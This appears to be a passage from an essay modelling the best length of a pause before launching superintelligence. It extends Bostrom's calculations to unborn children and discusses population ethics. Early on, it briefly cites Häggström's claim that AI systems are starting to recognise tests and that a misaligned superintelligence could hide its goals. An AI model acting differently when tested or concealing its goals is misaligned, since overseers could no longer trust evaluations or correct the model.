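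The fivefold gap between slow and rapid progress in the Forecasting Research Institute survey mostly reflects how powerful the AI is in each scenario. By 2030, AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, but it matches or surpasses the best humans in the rapid one. Although forecasters on both sides agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, the gap is weak evidence for waiting, because a pause would need to make equally powerful AI safer.

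Tests on existing AI can't settle the question either. Researchers could track how often each new model misbehaves, but a lower rate might mean only that the models had become better at recognising tests. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström cites growing evidence that today's systems are beginning to do this, and warns that a misaligned superintelligence might use the ability to hide its goals.

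A pause could even raise launch risk. Bostrom lists several ways this might happen, such as development moving to less careful countries or to the military. Computer hardware could also keep improving during the pause, and AI could then advance abruptly when the pause ended. I treat a fall in launch risk of a tenth each year as a hopeful assumption about a well-run pause.

### The break-even test

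We can still work out how much safer a pause would have to make the launch. The calculation uses p(0), the risk of launching now; p(t), the risk of launching after a pause of t years; and d, a person's chance of dying before the later launch. Under the loss rule, d also includes the chance that a catastrophe prevents a child from being born.

With a launch now, the person's chance of reaching the long life beyond it is 1 − p(0). With a pause, they have to survive both the wait and the launch, so their chance is (1 − d)(1 − p(t)). The pause is better for them if

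(1 − d)(1 − p(t)) > 1 − p(0), which is the same as p(0) − p(t) > d(1 − p(t)).

The cut in launch risk therefore has to be slightly larger than d(1 − p(t)), which is close to d when the later launch is fairly safe. The table applies this to a ten-year pause when the risk of launching now is 20 per cent. The chances of death are round figures close to current mortality and exclude global catastrophes. The figure for adults is the decade's expected deaths among existing people divided by the number of adults in the world. The last column gives the steady yearly fall in launch risk at which the pause breaks even.

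| Person | Chance of dying before launch | Cut in launch risk needed | Yearly fall needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn in a rich country | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 0.2% |
| Average child in the decade cohort | 3.4% | 2.8 points | 1.5% |
| Newborn in sub-Saharan Africa | 8% | 7 points | 4% |
| Average adult | 11% | 10 points | 7% |
| 80-year-old | 65% | Impossible | Impossible |

If safety work lowers the risk by a tenth each year, the pause cuts it by 13 percentage points and is better for everyone in the table except the 80-year-old. Even a perfectly safe launch in ten years would be worse for her than an immediate one with a 20 per cent chance of killing her, because she will probably be dead by then. If the risk falls by 3 per cent a year, the pause cuts it by about 5 points, which is enough to make the pause better for the average child in the cohort but not for the average adult or the African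 newborn.

For people already alive, the test holds under all three rules for unfilled roles, but for children not yet conceived, who make up nearly all of the cohort, it holds only under the loss rule.

For the African newborn, a one-year pause would be worse than launching now, but a ten-year pause would be better. Her chance of dying in the first year is about 4.5 per cent, which is more than half of her risk over the next ten years, and a one-year pause would lower launch risk by only 2 points even at the faster rate. She would benefit most from a launch that was already safe. The next best option would be a pause long enough for the fall in launch risk to exceed her risk of dying during it.

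The test leaves out the years a person lives during the pause. If a successful launch brings 1,400 years of life, ten years of childhood are worth about 0.7 of a percentage point of risk, which is more than the entire reduction a rich newborn needs. Slow delivery of treatments after a launch would also favour waiting.

Bostrom's model overstates the danger of waiting for most people. He gives everyone the same yearly chance of death, 1 in 40, to give a life expectancy of 40 years. At that rate, 22 per cent of existing people would die in ten years, compared with the nearly 8 per cent that the UN projections imply. This simplification hardly affects the choice between launching now and never launching, but it nearly triples the deaths he would attribute to a ten-year pause.

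Background catastrophes could also make waiting more dangerous, especially for the children. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year adds about one percentage point to each person's chance of dying before launch. That is small next to the risk an 80-year-old already faces, but it triples the rich newborn's risk. Bostrom worries that AI just short of superintelligence could raise the hazard by spreading the ability to make biological weapons or by setting off a major war. At a hazard of 1 per cent a year, launch risk would have to fall by about 8 per cent a year, rather than 1.5, for waiting to benefit the average child in the cohort.

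The differences between old and young also affect who should be trusted with the decision to launch. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which earlier weighed launch risk against background risk, found that a launch risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also raised the concern that selfish people who value their own survival have reason to accept an even higher risk. An ageing head of government who thought only of his own lifespan would have reason to launch well before it was in the children's interests.

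### Lewis's estimate for existing people

Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018) was an early attempt to estimate the value of reducing extinction risk without counting future generations. Lewis wanted to test the common belief that preventing extinction matters only to people who accept the total view.

He started with 7.6 billion people with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years in total. He then assumed that the risk of extinction was 1 per cent over the century, spread evenly, and that spending a billion dollars a year would reduce it by a hundredth, to 0.99 per cent. By his calculation, each billion dollars would save about 330,000 expected life-years.

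Dividing one number by the other gives about $3,000 per life-year, but Lewis reported a mean of $9,200 and a range of $1,500 to $26,000. He used ranges for his inputs, so the mean probably includes cases in which the money achieves very little. He concluded that reducing extinction risk was worse value than the best global health programmes but better than extra healthcare spending in rich countries.

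His result depends heavily on the assumed risk. In a discussion of *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader assumed a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within fifty years and the same proportional reduction in that risk for a billion dollars, which works out at $125 per life saved. Neither figure is based on evidence about what a billion dollars of safety research achieves.

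Another reader noted that an estimate can cover the next generation only by counting population sizes or counterparts. We can add the decade cohort to Lewis's method in this way. At ordinary lifespans, the children due over the next ten years have 99 billion life-years ahead of them, compared with 332 billion for people alive now. Under the loss rule, including them makes preventing extinction this year worth about 30 per cent more and lowers Lewis's mean cost from $9,200 to roughly $7,100 per life-year. Under the other two rules, nearly all of these children add nothing to the value of preventing extinction.

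The result is different for a catastrophe ten years from now. Lewis noted that a view limited to people alive today gives less and less weight to later risks, as those people die and newcomers replace them. By year ten, existing people would have lived about 80 billion of their 332 billion years, leaving 252 billion to lose. The children would have about 92 billion left, which raises the total to 344 billion. The children count under all three rules here, because they would already have been born. Including them removes the decline Lewis described, at least for the first ten years.

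A government could use Lewis's method to judge whether safety research is worth paying for, but not to decide how long to pause. In his model, lowering the risk takes only money, whereas during a pause people also die waiting for a launch.

### Häggström's objection

Häggström finds it abhorrent to accept high launch risks on the basis of calculations like Bostrom's. He was especially struck that Bostrom, who had helped make future generations a central concern of moral philosophy, now counted only people alive today. Bostrom says openly that he leaves other people's interests to later work, and that his analysis doesn't imply particular policies by itself. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for reckless conclusions.

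Häggström also argues that Bostrom's model leaves out what people want. He suspects that the average person would think it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to a thousand. His guess is plausible, since people care about their grandchildren's future as well as their own lifespans. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before any launch, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

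Bostrom answers those who refuse such a gamble that people die under the status quo too. About 170,000 die every day, and he says one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks waiting is safe, but it doesn't address consent. A supporter of moving quickly could respond that a pause is also imposed on people who would rather take the risk, including many who are too old or ill to outlive the pause.

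The reply is also much weaker for the children than for their grandparents. To an 80-year-old, dying in a failed launch may not seem very different from dying of old age within a few years. A child born in 2030 can expect to live to about 74 without superintelligence, and other children will be born after her. If a launch goes wrong in 2036, she dies at six and no more children are born. She would also have no say in a worldwide vote, because she would be too young or not yet born.

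## Calculating the best length of a pause with the children included

The break-even test can show that a ten-year pause is better than launching now, but not whether seven years would be better still. To find the best length, we need to know what people can expect from every possible launch date. Bostrom's paper has a formula for this, but it covers only people alive today. We can add the decade cohort with one extra term, which depends on how we treat unfilled roles.

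### Bostrom's formula for existing people

The simplest model in which Bostrom considers timing has three ingredients:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch. He sets it at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, so that people have 40 years left on average.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch. He sets it at 1/1,400, or about 0.07 per cent, which is roughly the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. Somebody who kept that rate for ever would live another 1,400 years on average.
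- p(t) is the launch risk after a pause of t years, and equals p₀ × exp(−rt). Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r measures how fast safety work lowers it. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105.

The number of years an existing person can expect to live is then

E(t) = (1 − exp(−m₀t))/m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁

The first part is their expected time alive before the launch, which is slightly less than t because some people die while waiting. The second part is their chance of being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. If launching today has a 20 per cent risk, an immediate launch gives 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years. A ten-year pause gives about 9 years before the launch and 1,014 after it, or 1,023 in total, which is 97 fewer.

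The best launch date is the one at which a little more waiting neither raises nor lowers E(t):

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is zero or less, it is best to launch at once. Equivalently, people should wait until launch risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). When safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, that level is 18.6 per cent. At that level, another year of work would raise the chance of a successful launch by a little over 2 per cent, about as much as people would lose through ordinary deaths in the same year.

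The table gives some of the results that Bostrom reports for different starting risks and rates of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
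| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best pause is longest when safety research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. If researchers can halve the risk every year, it soon falls to a level at which waiting longer does more harm than good. If they can remove only 1 per cent of it a year, waiting is hardly worth the deaths that occur in the meantime unless the risk is very high.

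Getting the launch date roughly right matters much more at a starting risk of 50 per cent than at 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, waiting the ideal eight months instead of launching today adds only 0.8 years to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. At 50 per cent, the ideal pause adds 210 years to a life expectancy of 700. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

Replacing the figure of 1,400 years with a much larger one would barely change the best length of a pause. One reader had complained that the figure looked arbitrary, and that a million or a billion years would make an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Under the formula, even if a successful launch made people immortal, the risk at which they should launch would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent. The best pause would still be about five months at a starting risk of 20 per cent and nine years at 50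 per cent. People who stand to gain an enormous amount want the best possible chance of getting it, and safety work and ordinary deaths affect that chance in the same way however large the gain is.

A much smaller gain from launching does change the best length of a pause. Bostrom also considers a launch that would give people 60 more years instead of 40, perhaps because ageing turned out to be very hard to cure. He uses this case only to ask whether to launch at all, but putting 60 years into the timing formula gives a best pause of nearly eleven years at a starting risk of 20 per cent.

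### Discounting and a better quality of life

Bostrom then lets people care less about years further away. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of present life, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The long life is then less than twice as valuable as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as valuable, so people have less reason to hurry.

He also considers a world in which life after a launch is twice as good as life now. Every year of delay is then a loss even for people who survive the pause. If life after the launch is good enough, discounting becomes a reason to launch sooner, because impatient people want the better years soon.

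Bostrom's last adjustment makes each extra year of life worth slightly less than the one before. Few people would toss a coin for double their remaining lifespan if tails meant immediate death. Bostrom represents this caution with a standard formula from economics and bases the degree of caution on studies of how people value years of life. The table adds each assumption to those above it and assumes that safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year.

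| Assumptions | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Discount rate of 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch also twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

A more elaborate version includes Bostrom's guess that safety progress is fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. For a wide range of risks, the best pause then starts when the system is ready and lasts between a few months and a few years. In several cases, existing people would benefit from reaching that point sooner. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Far fewer children would be born during such a pause than during a decade-long halt to development.

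### Adding the decade cohort

Bostrom's paper doesn't include these children, so the terms below extend his model. Let b be the number of births each year per existing person, and H the number of years of births we count. StatisticsTimes gives a world birth rate of 16 per 1,000 people, so b is 0.016. For the decade cohort, H is 10. For now we assume that no child dies before the launch and that every child alive at a successful launch, or born after it, has 1,400 years ahead.

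Under the loss rule, which treats an unfilled role as a life of zero length, a launch after t years (where t is no more than H) adds

b × [t²/2 + H × (1 − p(t))/m₁]

to the expected life-years per existing person. The t²/2 comes from the years that children live during the pause. By the launch there are b × t of them per existing person, and their average age is t/2. The rest of the term covers the long lives of the whole cohort if the launch succeeds, including children not yet born on the day. A failed launch deprives all of them of those lives.

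Under the harm rule, which counts only losses to children who come to exist, we instead subtract about

b × t × p(t)/m₁

The children's expected loss, in years of life, is the number of them born by the time of the launch, times the chance that the launch kills them, times the 1,400 years each would lose.

To apply the state-by-state rule, which compares people only within the same state of the world, we first have to decide which launch dates to compare. Suppose superintelligence would be safe from year eight but not before. A launch in year five would kill a three-year-old. If the government compares year five with launching today, the child has no complaint, because a launch today would also fail and would have prevented her birth. If it compares year five with year eight, she has a very strong complaint, because waiting would have given her a long life.

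When we compare all possible dates at once, every failed launch wrongs the children already born, because some later launch would have succeeded, so the sum is the same as under the harm rule. When we compare dates two at a time, as Thomas does, the children born before the earlier date count like existing people, and those born between the two dates count only if both launches succeed. In the table, the best date under the state-by-state rule is the one that wins every such comparison. As in the example of the child due in year five, we assume that research can only help.

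| Risk of launching now | Existing people only | Loss rule | Harm rule | State-by-state rule, dates in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | 0.7 years | 1.9 years | Launch now | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 10.9 years | 9.3 or 10.9 years | 10.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.6 years | 15.5 years | 15.5 years |

At a starting risk of 20 per cent, including the children lengthens the best pause by a little over a year under the loss rule and reduces it to zero under the harm rule. An eight-month pause would give each existing person 0.8 more years, but by then about 1 child would have been born for every 90 existing people. With a launch risk of 18.6 per cent and 1,400 years at stake for each child, the harm to these children comes to 2.8 years per existing person, more than three times the gain.

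At 50 per cent, the harm rule hardly changes the best pause for existing people, which is 9.4 years. This is partly a coincidence. As the pause goes on, more children are alive to be harmed, but each faces a lower risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the total expected harm to the children peaks after 9.5 years, and near that peak a slightly longer or shorter pause makes almost no difference to it.

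The rule also gives a second date, at 10.9 years, which scores slightly higher than the first, at 9.3 years. The difference is half a life-year per existing person. It arises because the calculation stops counting new births after year ten, so a longer pause lowers the risk to the cohort without exposing any more of its members. If we also counted children born in year eleven, this advantage would disappear. The same cut-off explains why the rules agree so closely at a starting risk of 80 per cent. By year fifteen the whole cohort has been born, so a failed launch can't leave any of its roles unfilled.

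Child deaths would shorten these pauses slightly. At the pre-launch death rates used earlier, about four million of the cohort would die in the second year of a pause. Counting these deaths reduces the loss-rule pause at a starting risk of 20 per cent from 1.9 years to about 1.7. The state-by-state rule would be affected more if failure at one launch date were independent of failure at another. At the same starting risk, launching now would then beat every pause in a two-way comparison, because some children would die in a late launch when an early one would have gone well.

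### How many years of births to count

The loss-rule results depend on counting exactly ten years of births. The table shows the results for more years, with the starting risk kept at 20 per cent.

| Years of births counted | Children as a share of existing people | Best pause under the loss rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 1.9 years |
| 20 | 32% | 3.0 years |
| 30 | 48% | 4.1 years |
| 50 | 80% | 6.0 years |
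| 100 | 160% | 10.0 years |

The table assumes a constant number of births, which is reasonable for the next few decades but too simple for a whole century, since StatisticsTimes expects deaths to overtake births in 2084. Even so, the UN Population Division expects 10.2 billion people to be alive in 2100, so there will still be many children to count long after the first decade.

The loss rule counts a role whatever its date, even when nobody fills it. So someone with a wide view can't justify stopping at ten years on the grounds that the number of births will be similar under either policy for about a decade and harder to predict after that. This would be a good reason if we needed to match each child with a counterpart.

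Another answer is to count births only up to the end of the longest pause under discussion, since later children will be born after the launch whatever the government chooses. But those children will be born only if the launch succeeds, so they have as much to gain from a safer launch as children born in the first decade. It would also be odd if the best pause grew from two years to four because somebody had proposed a thirty-year pause that nobody intended to adopt.

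Discounting is a less arbitrary way to limit the total. At 3 per cent a year, an endless series of equal yearly births has the same weight as 33 years of undiscounted births. If we discount everyone's life-years at that rate and count every future birth, the best pause under the loss rule is a little over six and a half years, compared with 2.6 years for existing people alone. But discounting gives less weight to a child merely for being born later, and people who find it unfair to ignore a child because of her identity will probably object to that too.

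Without any limit, the loss rule approaches the total view, on which safety takes priority over almost everything else. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated that reducing the risk to humanity's survival by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He contrasted this with a person-affecting view, whose supporters must also try to keep existing people alive long enough to benefit, which gives them a reason to want speed. In a footnote he set aside future people, except fetuses and fertilised eggs, because different policies would bring different individuals into existence. A wide view rejects this exclusion, but its supporters still need to explain how far into the future to count people.

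The loss rule tends towards the launch date that would be best if only humanity's survival mattered. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, that date comes when the proportional rate at which safety improves equals the background hazard. If safety is the chance of a successful launch and the background risk is roughly 0.1 per cent a year, as earlier, the best pause at a starting risk of 20 per cent is 29 years.

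Even a modest concern for later generations makes the best pause much longer. A reader of the version Bostrom posted online supposed that existing people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who might come after them. At a starting risk of 20 per cent, they would then wait about 11 years instead of eight months, and would still expect to live about 1,008 years. This partly answers Häggström's complaint that the model leaves out how much people care about the future, though the figure of a tenth is only an illustration.

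The harm rule and the state-by-state rule don't need a cut-off. Under either rule, the only children who count against a failed launch are those already born when it happens, so a child due in 2050 can't count against a launch in 2030. Someone who wants to include the decade's children but not those of the next thousand years therefore has a reason to prefer one of these rules, despite their odd results elsewhere.

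### A more realistic death rate

Bostrom's choice of death rate matters more than any of the decisions about children. His rate of 2.5 per cent a year would mean 207 million deaths a year among 8.3 billion people, or about 570,000 a day. In his introduction he gives 170,000 a day, which is about 0.75 per cent a year. INED estimates rates for 2026 of 0.68 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean, 0.72 in Asia, 0.75 in Africa and 1.14 in Europe. Even in Europe, which has many old people, the rate is less than half of his.

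The mismatch arises because he assumes a constant death rate, under which many people would die early on but some would live for a very long time. Half of those alive today would be dead within 28 years, yet a quarter would still be alive after 55. In reality, most people are young enough that their risk of death will stay very low for several decades and then become much higher. The difference matters a great deal for a pause of a few years, which would mostly fall in the low-risk part of people's lives.

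If we put 0.75 per cent into Bostrom's formula and keep everything else the same, the best pause at a starting risk of 20 per cent rises from eight months to 11.4 years. That is slightly too long, because today's population will age during the pause. To match the 650 million deaths projected among people now alive, their yearly death rate would have to rise from 0.76 to 0.87 per cent over the decade. With this rise included, the best pause is almost exactly ten years.

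The more realistic death rate therefore reverses the verdict on a ten-year pause. Compared with launching today, the pause lowers existing people's life expectancy by 97 years at Bostrom's rate, but raises it by 90 years at the more realistic rate, from 1,120 to about 1,210.

His adjustments for discounting and quality of life still lengthen or shorten the best pause as he describes, but from a different starting point. With a discount rate of 3 per cent and life after launch twice as good, he finds that people facing a 20 per cent risk should launch at once. If the death rate is 0.75 per cent instead, they should wait about 2.4 years. Anyone who expects life after launch to be far better than life now can therefore still favour a fairly short pause.

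Bostrom recognises that a fall in mortality would justify a longer wait. He imagines that people become confident that medicine will soon slow age-related decline by 90 per cent without superintelligence. Waiting fifty years to launch might then make sense, because it would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Actual death rates are already much lower than the one in his model, so part of this argument for waiting applies today.

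With the more realistic rates, including the children changes the length of the best pause much less at a starting risk of 20 per cent. Under every rule, the best pause now lasts between 10 and 11.5 years. The rules still give different answers about how high the risk must be to justify any pause at all. The table shows that threshold for each rule when safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year.

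| Yearly death rate | Existing people only | With the cohort, loss rule | With the cohort, harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, as in Bostrom's model | 18.6% | 16.5% | 21.2% |
| 0.75%, close to the current rate | 6.0% | 5.2% | 7.0% |

If the launch risk is 6.5 per cent, a government using the harm rule should launch now, but one using the loss rule should wait. At 3 per cent both should launch, and at 15 per cent both should wait. Correcting the death rate moves the threshold by more than 12 percentage points when we consider only existing people, while replacing the loss rule with the harm rule moves it by less than 5 points in either row.

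Under the loss rule, counting births over a longer period still lengthens the best pause. With realistic death rates and a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best pause is about 13 years if thirty years of births are counted and about 18 years if a hundred are. These figures are rough, because they depend on how quickly death rates rise as today's population ages.

### Slower safety progress

All of these long pauses rely on the assumption that safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also treats the productivity of safety research as unknown, but models the danger as a hazard that accumulates for as long as an AI system is in use. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe over a year. If the danger works like that, people who survive launch day are still at risk, and so are children born afterwards.

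Even with a single launch risk, the disagreement about unfilled roles returns if progress is slower. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by only 3 per cent a year, and existing people die at realistic rates. The best pause for them alone is a little over two years. Adding the decade cohort lengthens it to four or five years under the loss rule, depending on how many child deaths we subtract, but under the harm rule the government should launch at once. Existing people gain so little from waiting in this case that including the children can determine whether waiting is better, and the result depends on how we count those who would never be born.

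## Making the decision again as the children are born

The calculations so far have treated the length of a pause as one choice made at the start. In practice a government would review it. By year five, about 645 million of the decade's children would already exist and have a claim on the government, whatever it thought about children not yet conceived. So the government may want to abandon its original plan even if it has learned nothing new about the risk.

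### One group of children at years 0, 5 and 10

Suppose a hundred children are due in year one, and the government can launch at once or in year 5, 10 or 15. Launch risk again starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and a successful launch gives each child 1,400 years of life. The children cannot die of anything else before the launch, and waiting does them no harm. The table leaves out the adults.

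| Launch date | Launch risk | Loss rule: expected years per role | Harm rule: expected years lost per child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 20% | 1,120 | 0 |
| Year 5 | 11.8% | 1,235 | 165 |
| Year 10 | 7.0% | 1,303 | 97 |
| Year 15 | 4.1% | 1,343 | 57 |

Under the loss rule, which treats an unfilled role as a life of zero length, the children are a reason to wait until year 15. That reason is the same at years 5 and 10, so reviewing the decision then does not change it.

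Under the harm rule, which counts only losses to children who come to exist, the government should launch at year 0, when no children exist yet. Suppose parliament blocks the launch. At year 5, under the same rule, the government should wait until year 15, because waiting cuts each child's expected loss from 165 years to 57. At year 10, it should still wait. The risk has fallen exactly as everyone predicted, so the recommendation has changed only because the children have been born.

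A planner who counts only existing people changes her view less abruptly. At year 0 the children give her no reason either way, and from year 5 they give her a reason to be patient. The state-by-state rule, which compares people only within the same state of the world, gives the same pattern here if dates are compared in pairs and research can only help.

Reversals like the one under the harm rule make it hard for a government to keep to its plan. If a five-year pause would be best for the adults, the government may be unable to stop at five years, because by then the interests of the children born during the pause could favor extending it to fifteen. A government that foresees this has to choose between launching now and pausing for much longer than the adults wanted.

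### How far reviews would extend a pause

In Bostrom's simplest formula everyone has the same death rate, so adding children to the population doesn't change the risk at which the government should launch, but with realistic death rates it does. At a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best pause for people alive when it begins is almost exactly ten years. By the end of it, about 0.87 per cent of them are dying each year, and for their sake the government should launch once the risk is down to 7 per cent.

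But at year ten there are also about 1.29 billion children, most of them past the dangerous first months. If they die at roughly 0.2 per cent a year, the average death rate for everyone alive is 0.77 per cent and the acceptable launch risk drops to about 6.2 per cent. Getting the risk that low takes roughly another year of safety work. Later reviews add very little delay, because new births offset the ageing of everyone else while the risk keeps falling. If research stalled at that point, launching would be the better choice under the formula, since more people would die during further waiting with no gain in safety.

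So counting new children as they arrive doesn't by itself prolong a pause for ever. A more worrying possibility is that the people who make the decision keep putting off the launch. In a footnote, Bostrom compares a government facing its launch date to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water and keeps thinking "not today". He adds that the same thing could happen even if no single person is inconsistent. The people with influence over the launch may always be neither very old nor very sick, and so have a personal interest in waiting decades. By the time those decades have passed, a new cohort has replaced them, with its own reasons for delay.

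This could happen in his model, which assumes that the death rate after a successful launch is the one healthy people in their early twenties already have in rich countries. Someone with that death rate gains no safety from launching this year instead of next, so as long as research is still reducing the launch risk, she would rather wait. She might sincerely plan to launch when she is sixty, but if people in their twenties are in charge by then, they will want to wait too.

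Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless delay. He is more concerned about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over timing, which is roughly what a worldwide pause would need. The benefits of launching offer a partial remedy. Bostrom notes that even if nobody were dying, it could still be best to launch eventually, provided life afterwards was much better, people discounted the future and safety kept improving.

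### Amy, Bobby and two levers

Wide views also have a problem with repeated decisions that doesn't depend on risk or on anybody's age. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (Thornley 2024) shows this with a case called Two-Shot Non-Identity.

You first decide whether to create Amy, whose life would be barely good, at a welfare level of 1. You cannot reverse that choice. Later you decide whether to create Bobby, who would have a wonderful life at level 100. Neutrality about making happy people permits either option in each choice, taken separately. But if you create Amy and not Bobby, you produce the outcome that a wide view forbids in a single choice between the two of them.

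Thornley imagines two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby from being created. If the sequence is permissible, you may pull one lever and then the other. But if someone ties the levers together, you must pull both or neither. You are then choosing which of the two people to create, and pulling both levers is wrong. It seems odd that tying the levers together could change whether pulling both is permissible.

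If we instead say that the sequence is always wrong, then whether a friend should have a child depends on her past choices. If she once had a child with a worse life than this one would have, she must have this one too. And she must not have this one, however wonderful its life would be, if she once declined to have a child who would have been even happier.

A compromise is to condemn the sequence only if you foresaw the second choice, or intended all along to decline Bobby. This helps with some examples. Suppose a man believes his only surviving sperm sample is damaged and uses it to have a child, who is blind in one eye. The laboratory then finds an undamaged sample. Hardly anyone would say he must now have a second child. Thornley replies that the friend's case remains counterintuitive even if she foresaw everything, and he doubts that intentions affect what is permissible.

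He also argues against every compromise. If tying the levers makes no difference, it is wrong to pull the right lever after the left one. If past choices make no difference either, it is wrong to pull the right lever at all. But pulling it only means declining to create Bobby, so you would be required to create him, which contradicts neutrality. Parfit's version of the wide view and the loss rule avoid the problem because they are already incompatible with neutrality.

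### A pause renewed one year at a time

The same structure in AI policy requires births that a government's choices can move from one period to another. Imagine a million couples near the end of their fertile years. If the government renews the pause, they each have a child now, at level 1. If it launches, they wait, because they expect new medicine to keep them fertile. Five years later, the government decides whether to pay for late fertility treatment. The couples would need this treatment under either policy, and it would give each couple a child at level 100. Assume that nobody else is affected.

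On a wide view, it would be wrong to pass a single law that renewed the pause and ruled out the treatment if the only alternative were a law that allowed the launch now and paid for the treatment later. Each couple would have one child under either law, but under the second they would have a far happier child. However, a government that voted on the two questions separately could renew the pause this year and refuse the treatment in five years, and on a permissive wide view neither vote would be wrong. The same million children would be born, with the same lives, as under the first law.

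One might reply that separate votes leave more options open. With the levers untied, you can create both people or neither, and perhaps that is why creating only Amy becomes acceptable. Thornley, who credits this reply to the philosopher Olle Risberg, answers with a case involving four buttons: one creates Amy, one creates Bobby, one creates both and one creates neither. The reply implies that you may create only Amy, which goes against the spirit of a wide view because you could create only Bobby instead.

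A better version of the reply asks the agent to judge whole plans in advance. As long as a plan that ends with only Bobby is available, the agent may not choose one that ends with only Amy, whether the choice is made with buttons, tied levers or free levers. Once Amy exists, ending with only Bobby is no longer possible, and the agent may decline to create him. Meacham's matching rule appears to have this result, because it matches an existing person with herself, which leaves Bobby without a counterpart. If the agent did anything wrong, it was to create Amy without committing to create Bobby.

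A familiar puzzle about a hitchhiker stranded in the desert involves this kind of commitment. A selfish driver who can read faces will rescue her only if she will in fact pay him in town, so she does best to bind herself to pay. Thornley objects that the hitchhiker has reason to bind herself because doing so saves her life, whereas committing to create Bobby does nothing for Amy. If the commitment is good for Bobby, then existing benefits him, and it is hard to see why we aren't required to create him anyway. And after creating Amy, someone who can't bind herself must still decide whether to create Bobby, so the answer must again depend on the past or on the string.

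Someone with a wide view can answer the first objection. Clare's reason to wait two months never depended on waiting being better for a particular child, and whatever reason she has can also support a commitment. The second objection is harder to answer, because those who give the planning reply accept that what you may do now depends on what you did before, and they ask us to find that tolerable.

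The problem may be more tolerable than Thornley suggests, because ordinary preferences lead to it too. Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* describes someone who has no preference between coffee and tea, even if one of them comes with a dollar. On Monday she can have coffee and a dollar, or tea. On Tuesday she can have tea and a dollar, or coffee. She may choose tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, since each choice is fine by itself, but the opposite choices would have given her the same two drinks and two dollars.

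Wu discusses when small harms to many people can outweigh a large harm to one, but his diagnosis applies here too. We can judge each choice by its effects, or we can judge whole sequences of choices by their outcomes, and he thinks it is a mistake to hold a view to both standards at once. The philosopher Joe Horton objects that judging sequences makes your duty today depend on whether you will live to make tomorrow's choice. That dependence seems reasonable for a government, since whether its successor will follow the plan ought to affect what it does now.

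### Whole cohorts and single children

This problem is less serious for a whole cohort than for one couple. When launches are certain to go well and the number of children is the same either way, harm tracks total well-being, as it did for Ada, Ben and the three children. Differences in total well-being add up from year to year, so a series of renewals that are each permissible can't amount to a pause that would have been forbidden as a single law. Wu makes the general point that views which rank options consistently from pair to pair give the same answer by either standard.

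Matching children strictly by date of birth might remove the problem, but it would also excuse Clare, whose case made wide views attractive in the first place. *Infinite utility* (2021) matches this way, defining a "person at a time" as whoever is born at that time. If Amy would be born in 2030 and Bobby in 2035, they fill different roles and are never counterparts. The same would be true of Clare's two possible children, who would be born two months apart.

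If we allow matches between children born a few years apart, Clare's case returns, and so does the case of Amy and Bobby. The problem then arises only for births that a policy moves or prevents, such as the 130 million that would move if couples waited a year longer on average.

A failed launch leaves far more roles empty, but it doesn't reproduce Thornley's case exactly. His case requires an outcome in which Bobby exists and Amy doesn't, but a catastrophe that prevents the births of year one also prevents those of year six. The argument from equal numbers gives no protection here either, and one result is that the harm rule reverses.

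### Rules for reviewing a pause

Before a pause starts, the government should write down which births its reviews will count. Suppose that it uses the harm rule and reaches year five, and assume that no child dies before the launch. Launching then would expose the 665 million children born so far to a risk of 11.8 per cent, for an expected 79 million deaths. If the government waits ten more years and counts only children born in the first ten years of the pause, 1.34 billion children face a risk of 4.1 per cent, for an expected 55 million deaths, so it should wait. If it also counts children born in the following five years, the expected deaths from waiting rise to 83 million, so it should launch in year five.

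The loss rule's verdict also stays the same only if the cohort is kept fixed. If an official redefines "the next ten years" at the year-ten review, the cohort gains another 1.35 billion children who would benefit from a safer launch, which lengthens the pause by about a year.

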